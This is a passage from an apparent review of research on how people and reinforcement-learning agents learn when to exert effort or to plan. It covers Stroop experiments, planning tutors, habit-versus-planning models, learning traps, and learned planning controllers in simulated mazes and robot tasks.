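Training had two parts of 160 trials each. In the first part, the ink colour determined whether naming the colour or reading the word earned points. For example, naming the colour might always earn points when the ink was blue, and reading the word when it was some other colour. In the second part, the word determined which answer earned points. The informative colours appeared only with uninformative words, and the informative words only with uninformative colours.

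The 200-trial transfer phase combined the informative features for the first time. Naming the colour still earned points if only one of the two features had favoured it in training, but if both had, reading the word earned points instead. Someone who adds up the features should therefore make more effort on the trials where reading, the easier response, is rewarded.

The 30 participants were split into three groups of ten, in which none, 20% or 50% of the transfer trials had a single feature that favoured naming the colour. Each such trial strengthens the link between its features and effort, so the model predicts that groups with more of these trials will make more mistakes on the double-feature trials. Every group had 40 double-feature trials, and naming the colour was rewarded on exactly half of all transfer trials.

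Participants often made the predicted mistake of naming the colour when reading would have earned points, and they did so more in the groups with more single-feature trials. People generally avoid mental effort, so tired or bored participants should have drifted towards reading instead. The mistakes declined slowly. The fitted trend implies that the odds of a mistake fell by about three-quarters over the 40 trials, but mistakes were still elevated at the end. Bustamante and colleagues think that participants were gradually learning to treat the combination as a feature in its own right.

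The experiment included control trials to check that particular features were responsible. Reading the word was also rewarded on these trials, but their colour and word had predicted nothing in training. The odds of wrongly naming the colour were about 1.9 times as high on double-feature trials as on control trials.

The Learned Value of Control model also fitted the results far better than two simpler models. The comparisons used BIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters and on which lower is better. The first simpler model repeats whichever task has just earned points and switches after a failure. It scored 707.8, against 4.5 for the Learned Value of Control. The second learns direct links between colours or words and key presses. In a separate comparison, it scored 3,309, against 1,064 for the Learned Value of Control. Neither is a strong competitor, since the first does not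 use what is on the screen and the second cannot learn the value of a task such as naming the colour.

The control trials don't fit the model, however. They shared no colours or words with the single-feature trials, so the number of single-feature trials should not have affected them. Yet mistakes on the control trials rose across the groups about as steeply as mistakes on the double-feature trials. Much of the difference between the groups may therefore reflect a general rise in effort rather than carry-over from particular features.

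Bustamante and colleagues suggest that people learn a general value of effort sooner than the value of specific features. When they let the model learn its general weight faster, it reproduced the pattern on the control trials. But they made this change after seeing the results, and the revised model had a slightly worse BIC than the original (11.4 against 4.5). The model also predicted fewer mistakes when neither feature had favoured naming than when both had, but there was no significant difference in the experiment.

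Ten people per group is a small sample, and Bustamante and colleagues call for a larger replication. The comparison with control trials is the best evidence that specific features can lead people to try too hard, because each participant did both kinds of trial.

### Too little effort, or distraction?

*The influence of reward associations on conflict processing in the Stroop task* (Krebs, Boehler and Woldorff, 2010) reports an earlier experiment in which people always named the ink colour. Correct answers earned money for two of the four colours, and people named those colours faster and more accurately. But words that named a rewarded colour interfered more than other words, even though the words never predicted money. For example, if green ink earned money and red ink did not, the word GREEN printed in a third colour interfered more than the word RED printed in that same colour.

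The Learned Value of Control model explains this as a learned tendency to exert too little effort. When the word GREEN appears in green ink, a person can give the right answer and earn the money just by reading the word, without effort. The model therefore learns that effort is less worthwhile when the word GREEN is present, but not when RED is. When GREEN later appears in another colour, the task requires effort, and the model applies too little of it.

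Bustamante and colleagues acknowledge that these data are inconclusive, since a different learning rule or a preference for easier tasks could also explain them. Distraction is another possibility. *An examination of how reward associations facilitate and impair Stroop performance* attributes the impairment to people unintentionally prioritising irrelevant information related to a reward. On that account, people try as hard as before, but the word distracts them.

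The benefit for rewarded colours may also depend on the task. Krebs and colleagues found that mismatched words interfered less with rewarded colours than with unrewarded ones. According to *Proactive reward in conflict tasks*, a similar experiment had the opposite result with the Simon task, in which people must ignore where an item appears.

### How far attention carries over

Carrying learned effort over to new situations often helps. Lieder and colleagues describe an experiment in which people named the animal in a picture and ignored an animal name printed over it. For some species, the printed name was usually wrong, so people had to concentrate. When the printed name was wrong on new pictures, they later named those species faster than other species. They were slightly slower on those species when the printed name was right and concentration was unnecessary. The model reproduces this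 slowdown, taking 530 milliseconds to respond to those species and 527 to the others.

A learned level of concentration can also carry over to another task. In *Transfer of learned cognitive control settings within and between tasks*, Ileri-Tayar, Moss and Bugg (2022) trained people on a Stroop task in which some ink colours usually came with a conflicting word. Participants then did a Flanker task, in which they had to respond to one item and ignore its neighbours. They responded faster to conflicting items in those colours, although the colours no longer predicted conflict. This advantage appeared only in the first half of the Flanker task.

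People may drop an outdated way of paying attention faster than the model does. In a visual search experiment that Lieder and colleagues simulated, the target was always inside a green circle during training and then became equally likely to appear in any of four circles. At first, people were slower when the target was outside the green circle, but this bias soon faded. Lieder and colleagues suggest adding a mechanism that detects change and then speeds up learning, so that the model can match both people's slow learning and their fast unlearning.

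Learned effort can also fail to carry over. In *Selective reinforcement of conflict processing in the Stroop task*, Prével, Krebs and colleagues (2021) paid people for fast, correct answers, either mostly on trials where a word and its ink color conflicted or mostly on trials where they matched. In their third experiment, this changed how much the words interfered, but they found no evidence of a similar change on test items. Participants may have learned about particular stimuli rather than about conflict in general.

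### What planning tutors taught

Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies*, studied how learned planning strategies carry over to new situations. They built a computer tutor for the spider game, using a web with the largest rewards at the final locations, so players do best to inspect those locations first.

The tutor calculated how much worse each click was than the best one available. After a poor click, it highlighted the locations the player should have inspected and made her wait, with longer waits for worse clicks. Moving without any planning led to a 42-second wait.

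After ten rounds of training, participants took a test without feedback. One comparison group had received feedback only on their moves, and another had practised without feedback. Each row of the table comes from a separate experiment. Scores range from 0 for choosing routes at random to 100 for the best strategy or a close approximation.

| Test after training | Tutor | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
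|---|---|---|---|
| Same web | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Longer flight-planning task | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Flight-planning task a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Planning a road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

The flight-planning task had five steps instead of three, and each click cost three times as much, but the largest gains and losses were again at the end. The tutor's benefit carried over well to this task and lasted at least a day.

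In the road-trip task, participants looked up hotel prices by typing city names into a search engine, and the trip had to end in a city with an airport. Hotel prices varied most in those cities, so it was again best to start at the end, by looking up the possible final cities first. Tutored participants did so in 46.3% of rounds, compared with 39.4% in each of the other two groups that had practised the spider game. By the end of training, almost all tutored participants had started at the end, so most of the effect disappeared when the task looked different. Their advantage over people who had received feedback on their moves was not statistically significant.

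Participants had help with even this modest transfer, because Callaway and colleagues asked them before the road trips what they had learned and how it might apply to planning one. The researchers regard their estimate as a likely upper bound for transfer to real life.

In a follow-up experiment, people kept using the taught strategy in an environment where it was neither especially effective nor particularly ineffective. They had apparently learned the strategy without learning to recognise where it works. Keeping it probably did little harm there, but it would do much more in the reversed web from the earlier experiments, where starting at the final locations earns almost nothing.

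These experiments study planning itself, but mainly where people look first rather than how much they plan. Callaway and colleagues say the tutor improved decisions without making people think harder. The results therefore show that people can keep using a planning strategy after the conditions that suited it no longer hold, but not that they came to overvalue or undervalue planning as a whole.

### Moral rules and cost-benefit reasoning

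People can also learn which general way of deciding to trust. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,328 people in total. Participants made a choice in each of 13 realistic moral dilemmas and read what happened before going on to the next. In one dilemma, a man frozen by fear or cold is blocking the rope ladder that passengers are using to escape a sinking ferry. Pushing him off would probably kill him but let the others escape.

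For a randomly chosen group of participants, the option that cost-benefit reasoning favoured always turned out well and the option that a moral rule favoured always turned out badly, so pushing the man saved the other passengers. The outcomes were reversed for the remaining participants. If they pushed the man, he took the ladder down with him and everyone left below died.

Participants adjusted their choices to these outcomes. In the first experiment, which analyzed data from 387 people, the share choosing the cost-benefit option rose from 51.8% on the first dilemma to 68.2% on the last when that option turned out well. It fell from 55.7% to 44.3% when following rules turned out well.

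The dilemmas involved different acts and rules, and the rule sometimes favoured acting and sometimes holding back. Participants could therefore learn either about the two ways of deciding, cost-benefit reasoning and rule-following, or, more crudely, about whether to act at all. In each of the last three experiments, models of learning about ways of deciding best described more than 85% of participants when cost-benefit choices turned out well, but only 28% to 42% when following rules turned out well. In the latter case, most participants seemed to learn about acting or holding back. Maier and colleagues suggest that cost-benefit reasoning is easier to learn about because it is a single strategy, whereas each dilemma may involve a different rule.

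The second experiment tested whether this learning affected a real donation. Participants divided £200 between two charities, and Maier and colleagues carried out the decision of one person chosen at random. One charity promotes trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine research, and the other supports conventional medical research. People whose cost-benefit choices had turned out well gave the first charity £97.70 on average, while those who had done well by following rules gave it £86.73, a barely significant difference. In the third experiment, which had 834 people and three donation decisions, the difference across all participants was not significant.

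The effect was clearer among people whose choices strongly suggested that they had learned about ways of deciding. In the fourth experiment, these people showed the effect about two hours later on average, in what seemed to be an unrelated study by other researchers, so it is unlikely that they were just trying to please the experimenters. But Maier and colleagues identified these learners from choices made after the random assignment. Someone who already favoured cost-benefit reasoning might look like a learner in one group but not in the other, which could exaggerate the effect.

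The donations have no agreed right answer, so a change in donations does not count as maltransfer. However, whether a choice turned out well in the stories depended only on the participant's group, so the outcomes gave no evidence about medical trials.

These experiments are about which strategy people choose, cost-benefit reasoning or a moral rule, rather than how much they think. The dilemmas spelled out the likely consequences, and the main measure was which option people chose. Cost-benefit reasoning does resemble planning because it looks ahead to consequences, and a moral rule resembles a stored answer.

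### Which way the error goes

The learned value of effort can be too high or too low. Lieder and colleagues describe a person who puts in too much effort. She has learned to choose her words carefully on a certain topic, so when she receives an email about it, she starts composing a perfect reply even though she has to give a talk in five minutes. Effort can also become attractive in general. *The pleasure of effort* describes studies in which rats and children worked harder at a task if they had earlier been rewarded for a hard task instead of an easy one.

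By the same logic, an agent that has rarely benefited from planning should at first plan too little in a new situation that looks familiar. None of these experiments tested that case directly, because none first taught people that planning was useless and then made it valuable. Old attention habits faded in the Flanker and visual search tasks, which suggests that people can correct such errors. But people in those tasks kept getting corrective feedback, which someone who has almost stopped planning rarely gets.

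## Why a change can hide the value of planning

When the environment changes after a long stable period, an agent that seldom plans can keep undervaluing planning for three reasons. It may judge the value of planning from its stored answers, which look reliable because they have worked for so long. The cues it uses to decide whether to plan may look the same as before the change. And because it seldom plans, it has few chances to learn how much planning would now help.

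### A practised answer looks certain

An obvious guide to how far to trust a stored value is the amount of experience behind it. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, built a model of animal behaviour on this idea. A planner and a cache each estimate the value of every action, and each keeps track of the variance of its estimate, which measures how far off the estimate is likely to be. For action a in situation s, the model uses

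Q(s, a) = mean of Q_plan(s, a) if Var Q_plan(s, a) < Var Q_cache(s, a)

Q(s, a) = mean of Q_cache(s, a) otherwise

and then tends to choose the action with the highest value.

Early in training, the planner's estimates have the smaller variance, because one new fact about the environment immediately changes its estimates for all the actions that lead there. But the planner can't search a large tree completely, so every step of simulation adds some error. After long training, the cache's estimates can therefore have the smaller variance, especially for actions several steps from the reward. In the simulations, the cache took control of a rat's lever press, while the planner kept control of the last step, going to the food tray. This fits the finding that rats with long training keep pressing for food they no longer want.

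The variance of a cached value depends on past experience with the action, not on the present goal. When a rat learns, away from the lever, that the food makes it sick, the planner's value for pressing the lever falls, but the cached value and its variance stay the same. The model therefore keeps using the cache, even though the planner's value is already correct.

In this model both systems always produce an estimate, so relying on the cache saves no thinking. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, proposed a model that decides beforehand whether to plan. It starts from what the agent would gain by learning the exact value of one action. Let a₁ be the action with the highest stored value and a₂ the runner-up. If the true value of action a is x, then

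Gain(a, x) = Q(a₂) − x if a is a₁ and x < Q(a₂)

Gain(a, x) = x − Q(a₁) if a is not a₁ and x > Q(a₁)

Gain(a, x) = 0 otherwise

So the agent gains only if the information changes its choice. It doesn't know x in advance, so it averages the gain over the values that the cache treats as possible. The result is the value of perfect information about that action, and the agent plans only if

VPI(a) > R̄ × τ

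where R̄ is the average reward it has recently earned per unit of time and τ is the time planning takes.

Suppose a driver's stored values are 10 points for the motorway and 6 for a back road. She earns 6 points an hour on average, so a minute spent planning loses her 0.1 points. While the motorway is new to her, her estimate of its value has a standard deviation of 4. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve, the expected gain from checking the motorway's value is 0.33 points, so she plans. With practice the standard deviation falls to 2 and the expected gain to 0.017, so she stops planning. At a standard deviation of 1, the expected gain is 0.000007. If the motorway then closes and its value drops to 0, planning would gain her 6 points. Her estimate of the gain is still 0.000007, because she calculates it from a stored distribution that the closure has not changed.

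Keramati and colleagues simulated an animal that pressed a lever for food whose value then dropped from 1 to −1. When the drop came after 40 rewarded trials, the animal was still planning and changed its behaviour at once, but after 240 it had stopped planning and at first kept pressing. Viejo reproduced this result with an independent version of the program in *Speed/accuracy trade-off between the habitual and the goal-directed processes*.

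This calculation does not include the planner's knowledge. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that spoken instructions could therefore make the planner more accurate without affecting the decision to consult it. But in the model of Daw and colleagues, the decision depends on how certain the planner's estimates are. They suggest that when an animal encounters the devalued food again, the planner's estimate of the food's value becomes more certain, and the planner can regain control.

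### Why a new goal causes no surprise

One might expect surprise to alert the agent. Cached values do change in response to surprise, through the prediction error

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the situation the action led to, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The agent then adds a fraction of δ to its stored value. It can calculate δ only after acting, because both r and s′ are results of the action. A new goal changes neither the stored values nor the roads, so the commuter with a new job has no prediction error as she passes one familiar junction after another. The first comes when she arrives at the old building. If her reward still depended on reaching that building, there would be no error even then.

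A single surprise also corrects very little. With the simplest version of this rule and a route of ten junctions, the first disappointing trip changes only the stored value at the last junction. The second trip also changes the value at the ninth, and the value at the first junction does not change until the tenth trip. Each value then changes gradually because, as Lee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Importance of prefrontal meta control in human-like reinforcement learning*, old information fades only as contradictory experience accumulates. If the driver's value for the motorway were a plain average of 100 trips worth 10 each, she would need 67 trips worth 0 before it fell below the back road's value of 6.

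### When the cues stay the same

Many metacontrol policies use other cues, such as whether the road is familiar, and their output is the same whenever those cues are the same. For example, a commuter who plans only on unfamiliar roads will not plan on the way to her new job if the first few miles are the ones she has always driven, even if planning would now help a lot.

Even a cue that responds to the change may have no effect. In the weighted sums from earlier sections, experience changes each weight in proportion to the size of its feature. If a driver has never seen a diversion sign, that feature has been 0 on every trip, so its weight has kept its starting value. When she sees her first sign, she has not learned to treat it as a reason to plan. She may still plan if the starting weight is high, or if her policy treats anything unfamiliar as a reason to plan.

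A change can also make a cue misleading. Suppose light traffic has always meant that a driver's usual route was clear and she didn't need to plan. When a bridge on that route closes, the road leading to it becomes quiet too, so she doesn't plan on the days when she should.

### No planning, no evidence

Someone who has burned a hand on a stove may avoid stoves and never discover that most of them are cold. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. Learners repeat what has worked, so they are biased against options that at first seem worse than they are. They avoid these options and so don't correct the mistake, as they would if they had overrated an option and tried it again.

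The bias can arise even when the learner keeps trying the option. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers an option whose results average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice. If those two results average above 0, she tries it ten more times, and otherwise only once more. After a first average of +1, her final average is expected to be 2/12, or 0.17, because ten new results dilute the first two. After a first average of −1, it is expected to be −2/3, because there is only one new result. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but bad ones are diluted less, so overall her final average is expected to be 0.141 below the true value, and 58.7% of such learners end up with a negative average.

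Denrell proves that averaging produces this bias for any distribution of results, provided that a better start always leads to a larger second sample. Learners who weigh all the evidence correctly have accurate beliefs on average, but with bell-shaped distributions more than half of them still underestimate the true average. The bias disappears as samples grow, but a learner who has nearly stopped sampling benefits little from this.

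Planning can be such an option, because the agent learns the value of planning by doing it, and the results vary from day to day. An agent that has just planned can compare its new choice with the one it would otherwise have made. An agent that acts at once has no second choice to compare, so it doesn't learn whether planning would have made a difference, even when it sees how well it did.

Experiments on actions, rather than planning, show how long false beliefs can last under these conditions. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) calls a false belief that persists despite extensive experience a learning trap. In the task, people decided whether to approach cartoon bees. Friendly bees gave a point and dangerous ones took away three. Dangerous bees had a combination of two features, such as six legs and a striped body. *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis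 and Hayes, 2021) reports that fewer than a quarter of people learned the full rule when they saw the outcome only for bees they approached. Most used a single feature, for instance by avoiding every bee with six legs. That earns 8 points in every 16 trials instead of 12, and people who do it never find out that some six-legged bees are friendly. When people saw every bee's outcome, most learned the full rule.

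Lee, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments*, tested what happens when the rule then changes. After 64 trials, a different combination of features became the dangerous one, and people had 96 more trials to adapt. Of the people who saw outcomes only for bees they approached, 21 had settled on a one-feature rule that kept them away from all the bees affected by the change. Nineteen of them were still using that rule at the end, and none of the 21 noticed the change. Of those who had learned the full rule before the change, 69% noticed it.

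In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues told people before they started that the bees' behaviour might change once. The warning greatly helped those who had already learned the full rule. Among those in the same trap as before, 93% kept a one-feature rule, and only one person noticed the change. Knowing a change was possible did not lead them to approach the bees that would have revealed it.

Lee and colleagues suggest that trapped learners had stopped attending to the feature that mattered. That would be another case of missing cues, but the experiment can't separate it from avoidance, because the people who ignored the feature also avoided the informative bees. The experiment also doesn't show that people fall into the same trap with planning. The most direct evidence for that comes from the spider game, where He and colleagues found that a few players were reluctant to explore, but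 the environment in that game never changed.

False beliefs don't always persist. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) led people to think that one of two identical bags was better, then let them draw freely from both. The false belief persisted when bad draws lost money, but not when good draws won money and bad draws cost nothing. But Li and colleagues found that frequent small losses made the bee trap less common, so losses alone don't determine whether a learner gets stuck. The false belief in the bag study also didn't reduce people's earnings, because the bags were identical.

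### The two routes after the change

The commuter's two routes show how much a person can lose by holding such a belief. Route A is always worth 10, and planning subtracts 1 from the value of whichever route she takes. Route B used to be worth 14 on one day in ten and 5 otherwise, so planning had a net value of −0.6, which she learned correctly. Now a new bypass makes B worth 14 on half of all days.

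Without planning, she still does best to take A, because B averages only 9.5. With planning, she takes B on the good days and A on the others, which averages 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 = 12. That is 2 more than she gets by always taking A. After subtracting 1 for the planning itself, planning is now worth +1, while her learned estimate is still −0.6.

Each time she plans, she sees what it earned her compared with simply taking A. The result is +3 if B is good that day and −1 if it isn't. Suppose she moves her estimate a tenth of the way towards each result. After n planned trips, it will on average be

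1 − 1.6 × 0.9ⁿ

which gives −0.44 after one trip, −0.05 after four and +0.06 after five. She therefore needs about five planned trips before she sees that planning is worthwhile. With luck, two good days in a row are enough.

If she planned every day, she would need only a week. But an agent that estimates the value of planning at −0.6 has little reason to try it. If she plans on 2% of her trips, she will make about 250 trips before she has planned five. She loses an average of 1 point on each of the other 245, or about 245 points in total.

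Nothing on those 245 trips alerts her to the change. She takes A, expects 10 and gets 10, so there is no prediction error. Her average reward stays the same, and so does the value she puts on her time. A closed road would have been easier to discover, because changes are hardest to detect when they make a better option available without making the old one worse.

A planning rate of 2% is plausible. The Learned Value of Control model chooses by drawing at random from its probability distribution over values, and an agent could decide whether to plan in the same way, planning only when the draw is above zero. Before the change, the results of planning had a standard deviation of 1.2. After 16 planned trips averaging −0.6, the standard error of that average is 0.3, so a draw is above zero about 2.3% of the time. After 36 planned trips with the same average, it is above zero only 0.13% of the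 time, or about once in 740 decisions. The agent therefore checks for changes less often as it gains experience in a stable environment.

Checking rarely may still be the right policy. If the commuter planned on 10% of trips instead of 2%, she would recover after about 50 decisions and lose only about 45 points. But before the change, each planned trip loses 0.6 points on average, so the extra planning lowers her score by 0.048 points per decision. It improves her total score only if a change like this comes more often than about once in 4,200 decisions. Denrell and March similarly point out that protection against the hot stove effect raises the chance of persisting with options that really are poor. *The Impact of Prior Beliefs about Volatility on Adaptive Behavior* reports that participants in a stable environment who wrongly expected change explored more and chose less accurately.

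### Why overestimates are easier to correct

Now suppose the commuter learned her policy when planning was worth +1, and the bypass then closes, so planning is worth −0.6 again. She thinks planning is worthwhile, so she plans on every trip and keeps getting evidence of what planning is worth. On average, her estimate after n trips is −0.6 + 1.6 × 0.9ⁿ, which falls below zero on the tenth trip. She loses 0.6 points on each of those ten trips, or 6 in all, compared with about 245 for the opposite mistake.

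Both of her estimates were off by 1.6, so the size of the error explains little of the difference. An agent that overrates planning keeps planning and collecting evidence about it, while an agent that underrates planning stops doing both. Over many changes in both directions, overplanning should therefore be short-lived, and most of the lasting mistakes should be underplanning.

Bad luck can trap the commuter in the same way even if nothing changes. If planning is worth +1 and her estimate is correct, seven planned trips in a row on which B turns out to be bad will lower the estimate to −0.04. Any given seven planned trips have a 1 in 128 chance of all going this way. Once her estimate is below zero, she again plans on only 2% of trips and takes about 100 decisions on average to recover.

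An agent can correct an overestimate of planning's value only if it can see what its planning achieved and what resources it used. Large gains and losses unrelated to planning, like those in the obscure version of Krueger and colleagues' flight game, can hide the waste of too much planning as easily as the benefit of planning. An agent that isn't penalized for its thinking time may never learn that it thinks too long. Correction can be slow even when evidence is plentiful, as in the Stroop experiment of Bustamante and colleagues.

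### Where the argument fails

The argument is weakest when the change is obvious. The driver has no precise stored value for a road she has never used, and in the model of Keramati and colleagues, a wide range of possible values makes checking worthwhile. Daw and colleagues likewise expect unexpected changes in a task to favour planning, because recent experience is then scarce and the planner makes better use of it. Their model also assumes that the environment may change at any time, so older evidence counts for less and the cache never becomes fully certain. When the simulated animal had to learn about two actions and two rewards, it had less experience of each, and the planner stayed in control even after long training.

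Planning also continues when two options have nearly the same value. In Keramati and colleagues' simulations, an animal with two equally good levers was still planning after 240 trials, because even a small error in the stored values could change its choice. It responded at once when one of the rewards lost its value. An animal is therefore most likely to miss a change when one option's stored value has long been clearly higher than the rest. As of 2011, nobody had tested that prediction with two levers of clearly different value.

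Quick feedback can bring planning back when a learned response starts to fail. After 240 trials, the simulated animal that kept pressing for unwanted food started planning again after a delay. The test gave it no food, so its average reward fell and it gave up less reward by taking time to plan. The stored values of its two actions also moved closer together, which made planning more valuable. Keramati and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task where people learned which responses won money and the rule then reversed without warning. People took longer to respond while they were working out the new rule, and in the model planning returned a few trials after the reversal.

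But noticing a failure doesn't guarantee a good recovery. In the bee experiment, some people used a one-feature rule that led them to approach the newly dangerous bees. They got stung, and 67% noticed the change. Most gave up their old rule, but most of them never learned the new one.

In other cases planning really is useless, because the planner's model of the world is also out of date. Suppose the commuter plans with old traffic information, which still shows B as good on one day in ten, but those days are unrelated to the real traffic. On those days she takes B and gets 9.5 on average instead of 10. Planning then gives her an average of 0.1 × 9.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.95 before subtracting the cost of planning, so it is worth 9.95 − 10 − 1 = −1.05. She is right not to plan until she updates her information, and persuading her to plan more before then would make her worse off. Keramati and colleagues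 assume that the planner has perfect information, and they acknowledge that their rule can waste time on planning when that information is imperfect.

A planner with an accurate map can still produce outdated answers if it uses stored values for part of the search. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal-directed spectrum* provides evidence that people plan this way and look less far ahead under time pressure. A driver who plans her first three turns and then relies on her old value for the motorway will choose the closed motorway again. If she compares this choice with the one she would have made without planning, she will find that planning changed nothing, and her already low estimate of its value will fall further. The comparison is accurate for planning three turns ahead, but it doesn't show whether planning far enough to reach the closure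 would help.

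## Learned planning control in simulated agents and robots

People come to any experiment with years of planning experience, so researchers can't know exactly what shaped their metacontrol policies. With an artificial agent, researchers choose the training and can record every decision to plan. Three recent systems use reinforcement learning to learn when to plan in simulated mazes, puzzles and robot tasks.

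An agent with learned planning control has a reactive policy and a controller, which applies the metacontrol policy. Either can fail while the other still works. A shift for the reactive policy puts it in situations that its training did not cover, so its actions may be wrong. A shift for the controller changes how its inputs relate to the benefit of planning. For example, a driver who has arrived in many unfamiliar towns has no stored route for the next one, but she knows from experience that she should check the map. The new town is a shift for her routes but not for her rule about when to plan. If she then takes a job with a strict starting time, her usual route still works, but her rule may not, because she learned it when a few minutes of planning hardly mattered. An experiment can find metacontrol misgeneralization only if it includes a shift for the controller.

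### A network that pauses to simulate a route

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, trained a neural network on a maze game and compared it with 94 people who played the same game online. The maze is a four-by-four grid with walls, and a player who walks off one edge reappears at the opposite one. Each round lasts 20 seconds and has new walls and a new hidden goal. The player explores until she finds the goal, is moved to a random square, and then has to return to the goal as many times as she can in the time left.

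At every step, the recurrent network receives its location, its last action and reward, the positions of the walls and the time elapsed. It carries information forward between steps, so it can keep track of where the goal was. The network serves as both reactive policy and controller, so it can either move in one of four directions or simulate a route of up to eight moves. It draws the simulated moves from its current policy, and a learned world model predicts where each one leads. The network then receives the list of moves and whether the route reached the goal, and chooses again.

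A real move takes 400 milliseconds of the 20 seconds, and a simulated route takes 120. Planning has no other penalty, so a simulated route saves time overall if it avoids more than about 0.3 of a move on average. Jensen and colleagues gave the network no rule about when to plan. They trained it on eight million rounds with an algorithm related to the REINFORCE method from the spider game, then froze its connections.

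The five networks that Jensen and colleagues trained this way planned on about 30% of steps, but this took only about 11% of their time because simulating a route is quick. The networks planned more when they were far from the goal and at the start of each return trip, and people thought for longer in the same situations. To estimate thinking time, the researchers subtracted from each person's response time the delay they would expect based on rounds in which the screen showed the best route. They then made the networks follow each person's moves and recorded how likely the networks were to plan at each point.

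This probability had a correlation of 0.186 with the person's thinking time, which is well above chance but accounts for only about 3.5% of the variation. Distance to the goal was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.272. After Jensen and colleagues removed the effect of distance, the networks' correlation fell to 0.070. The networks therefore capture a little of human planning beyond the tendency to think longer about longer routes.

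Experiments that interfere with planning give better evidence that the networks plan at useful moments. When Jensen and colleagues blocked planning altogether, the networks collected fewer rewards. Rewards also fell when the researchers shuffled the timing of the simulated routes but kept their number the same, so the networks had learned when to plan as well as how often.

Another test checked that the benefit came from the simulated routes rather than from extra computing. Just after a network had found the goal, Jensen and colleagues made it simulate a set number of routes and counted the moves it then needed to get back. The count kept falling up to at least 15 simulated routes, but it fell much less when they withheld the results of the simulations. (Fifteen routes take 1.8 seconds, the time of four and a half moves, so the network was not necessarily wrong to plan less than that.)

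About 270 million different rounds are possible, and training covered about 2.9% of them, so most of the test mazes were new. A route memorised in one maze doesn't help in the next, but the networks handled new mazes without any change to their connection weights. However, the tests involved no distribution shift for the controller, because the new mazes came from the same generator as the old ones, the walls were always among the inputs, and the goal changed only between rounds. The results don't show whether the controller would plan more if the goal moved halfway through a round.

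Networks of all sizes also planned most early in training and relied more on immediate choices as they improved. This makes sense while the mazes stay the same in kind, because a better reactive policy leaves less for planning to correct. But further training of this sort would also make an agent less likely to plan in a different kind of maze.

### Choosing between reacting and planning

The agent in *When to Plan*, by Adam Labiosa and Josiah Hanna, has a controller separate from its reactive policy. The reactive policy consists of four neural networks that learned to imitate a planner. The planner searches an accurate model of the environment and can produce a short, medium or long sequence of moves. The controller chooses between the reactive policy and the three lengths of plan. It chooses again after a single reactive move or after the agent has carried out the whole plan.

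Every move carries a penalty of 1, and planning k moves adds a penalty of αk, where α is normally 0.5. Ten reactive moves therefore carry a total penalty of 10, while planning them first raises it to 15. The controller is trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to reach the goal with the lowest total penalty.

Labiosa and Hanna used five simulated environments. In Box Push, the agent must push three boxes onto targets, and a box pushed into the wrong corner is permanently stuck. In DoorKey, it must fetch a key and unlock a door. In Fetch, a robot arm with seven joints reaches around obstacles. The other two environments are a maze and an open space with objects to navigate around. Each environment normally had 20 tasks, and the reactive policy was trained on only ten of them. In the table, returns closer to zero are better.

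| Environment | Learned controller | Always react | Always short plans | Always medium plans | Always long plans | Controller's choices that were reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push | −24.3 | −133.0 | −306.1 | −44.7 | −59.8 | 44.4% |
| DoorKey | −25.1 | −135.2 | −126.7 | −27.2 | −32.0 | 23.8% |
| Fetch | −12.2 | −132.4 | −51.0 | −70.7 | −30.0 | 77.0% |
| Maze | −19.3 | −56.2 | −89.6 | −37.8 | −24.5 | 51.1% |
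| Navigation | −39.6 | −140.8 | −41.2 | −45.4 | −46.9 | 20.0% |

The controller did better than every fixed choice in all five environments. Its advantage was large in Box Push and Fetch, but in Navigation an agent that always made short plans did almost as well. The last column counts choices, not moves, because one long plan in Box Push covers up to 15 moves.

Labiosa and Hanna report a near-equal split between reacting and planning in three environments, and they take this as a sign that the controller can tell which tasks are familiar to the reactive policy. The split was near equal in Box Push and Maze, but in DoorKey, which they also seem to count, the controller reacted on fewer than a quarter of its choices.

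The ten unfamiliar tasks are new only to the reactive policy, because the controller practised on them during its own training. Labiosa and Hanna describe no tasks held back from the controller, so its scores show that it learned a good rule for these tasks, but not how well the rule would work on others.

### Why the controller does not receive the raw state

The reactive policy receives the full state of the environment, such as an image of the maze. The controller receives only an uncertainty score, the distance to the goal and its previous choice, plus the same information from its last three decisions.

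The score measures how unsure the four networks are about the next move. Where the agent chooses between separate actions, it is the entropy of their average prediction,

u = −Σ P̄(a) ln P̄(a)

where P̄(a) is the average probability that the networks give to action a. Suppose the agent can go left or right. If all four networks give left a probability of 0.9, u is 0.33. If two of them favour left by that margin and two favour right, the average is 0.5 for each and u is 0.69. For the robot arm and the open space, where actions vary continuously, the score is the variance between the networks' outputs.

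Labiosa and Hanna withhold the raw state from the controller because a controller that received it might learn which particular mazes need planning. In a maze unlike any in its training, its decision about whether to plan would then be no more reliable than the reactive policy's choice of move. A rule such as "plan when the networks' uncertainty is high" can still apply in unfamiliar mazes.

The raw state also contains no information about the reactive policy's current skill. A controller that learned to plan in a particular maze might keep planning there after the reactive policy had mastered it. The controller's inputs must be available without a search, since the advantage of reacting is that it saves search time.

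This argument is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly, because Labiosa and Hanna removed inputs one at a time and never added the raw state. Removing the uncertainty score lowered the return in Box Push from −24.3 to −73.9. Removing the earlier decisions lowered it to −110.7, perhaps because the remaining inputs didn't show whether the agent was making progress.

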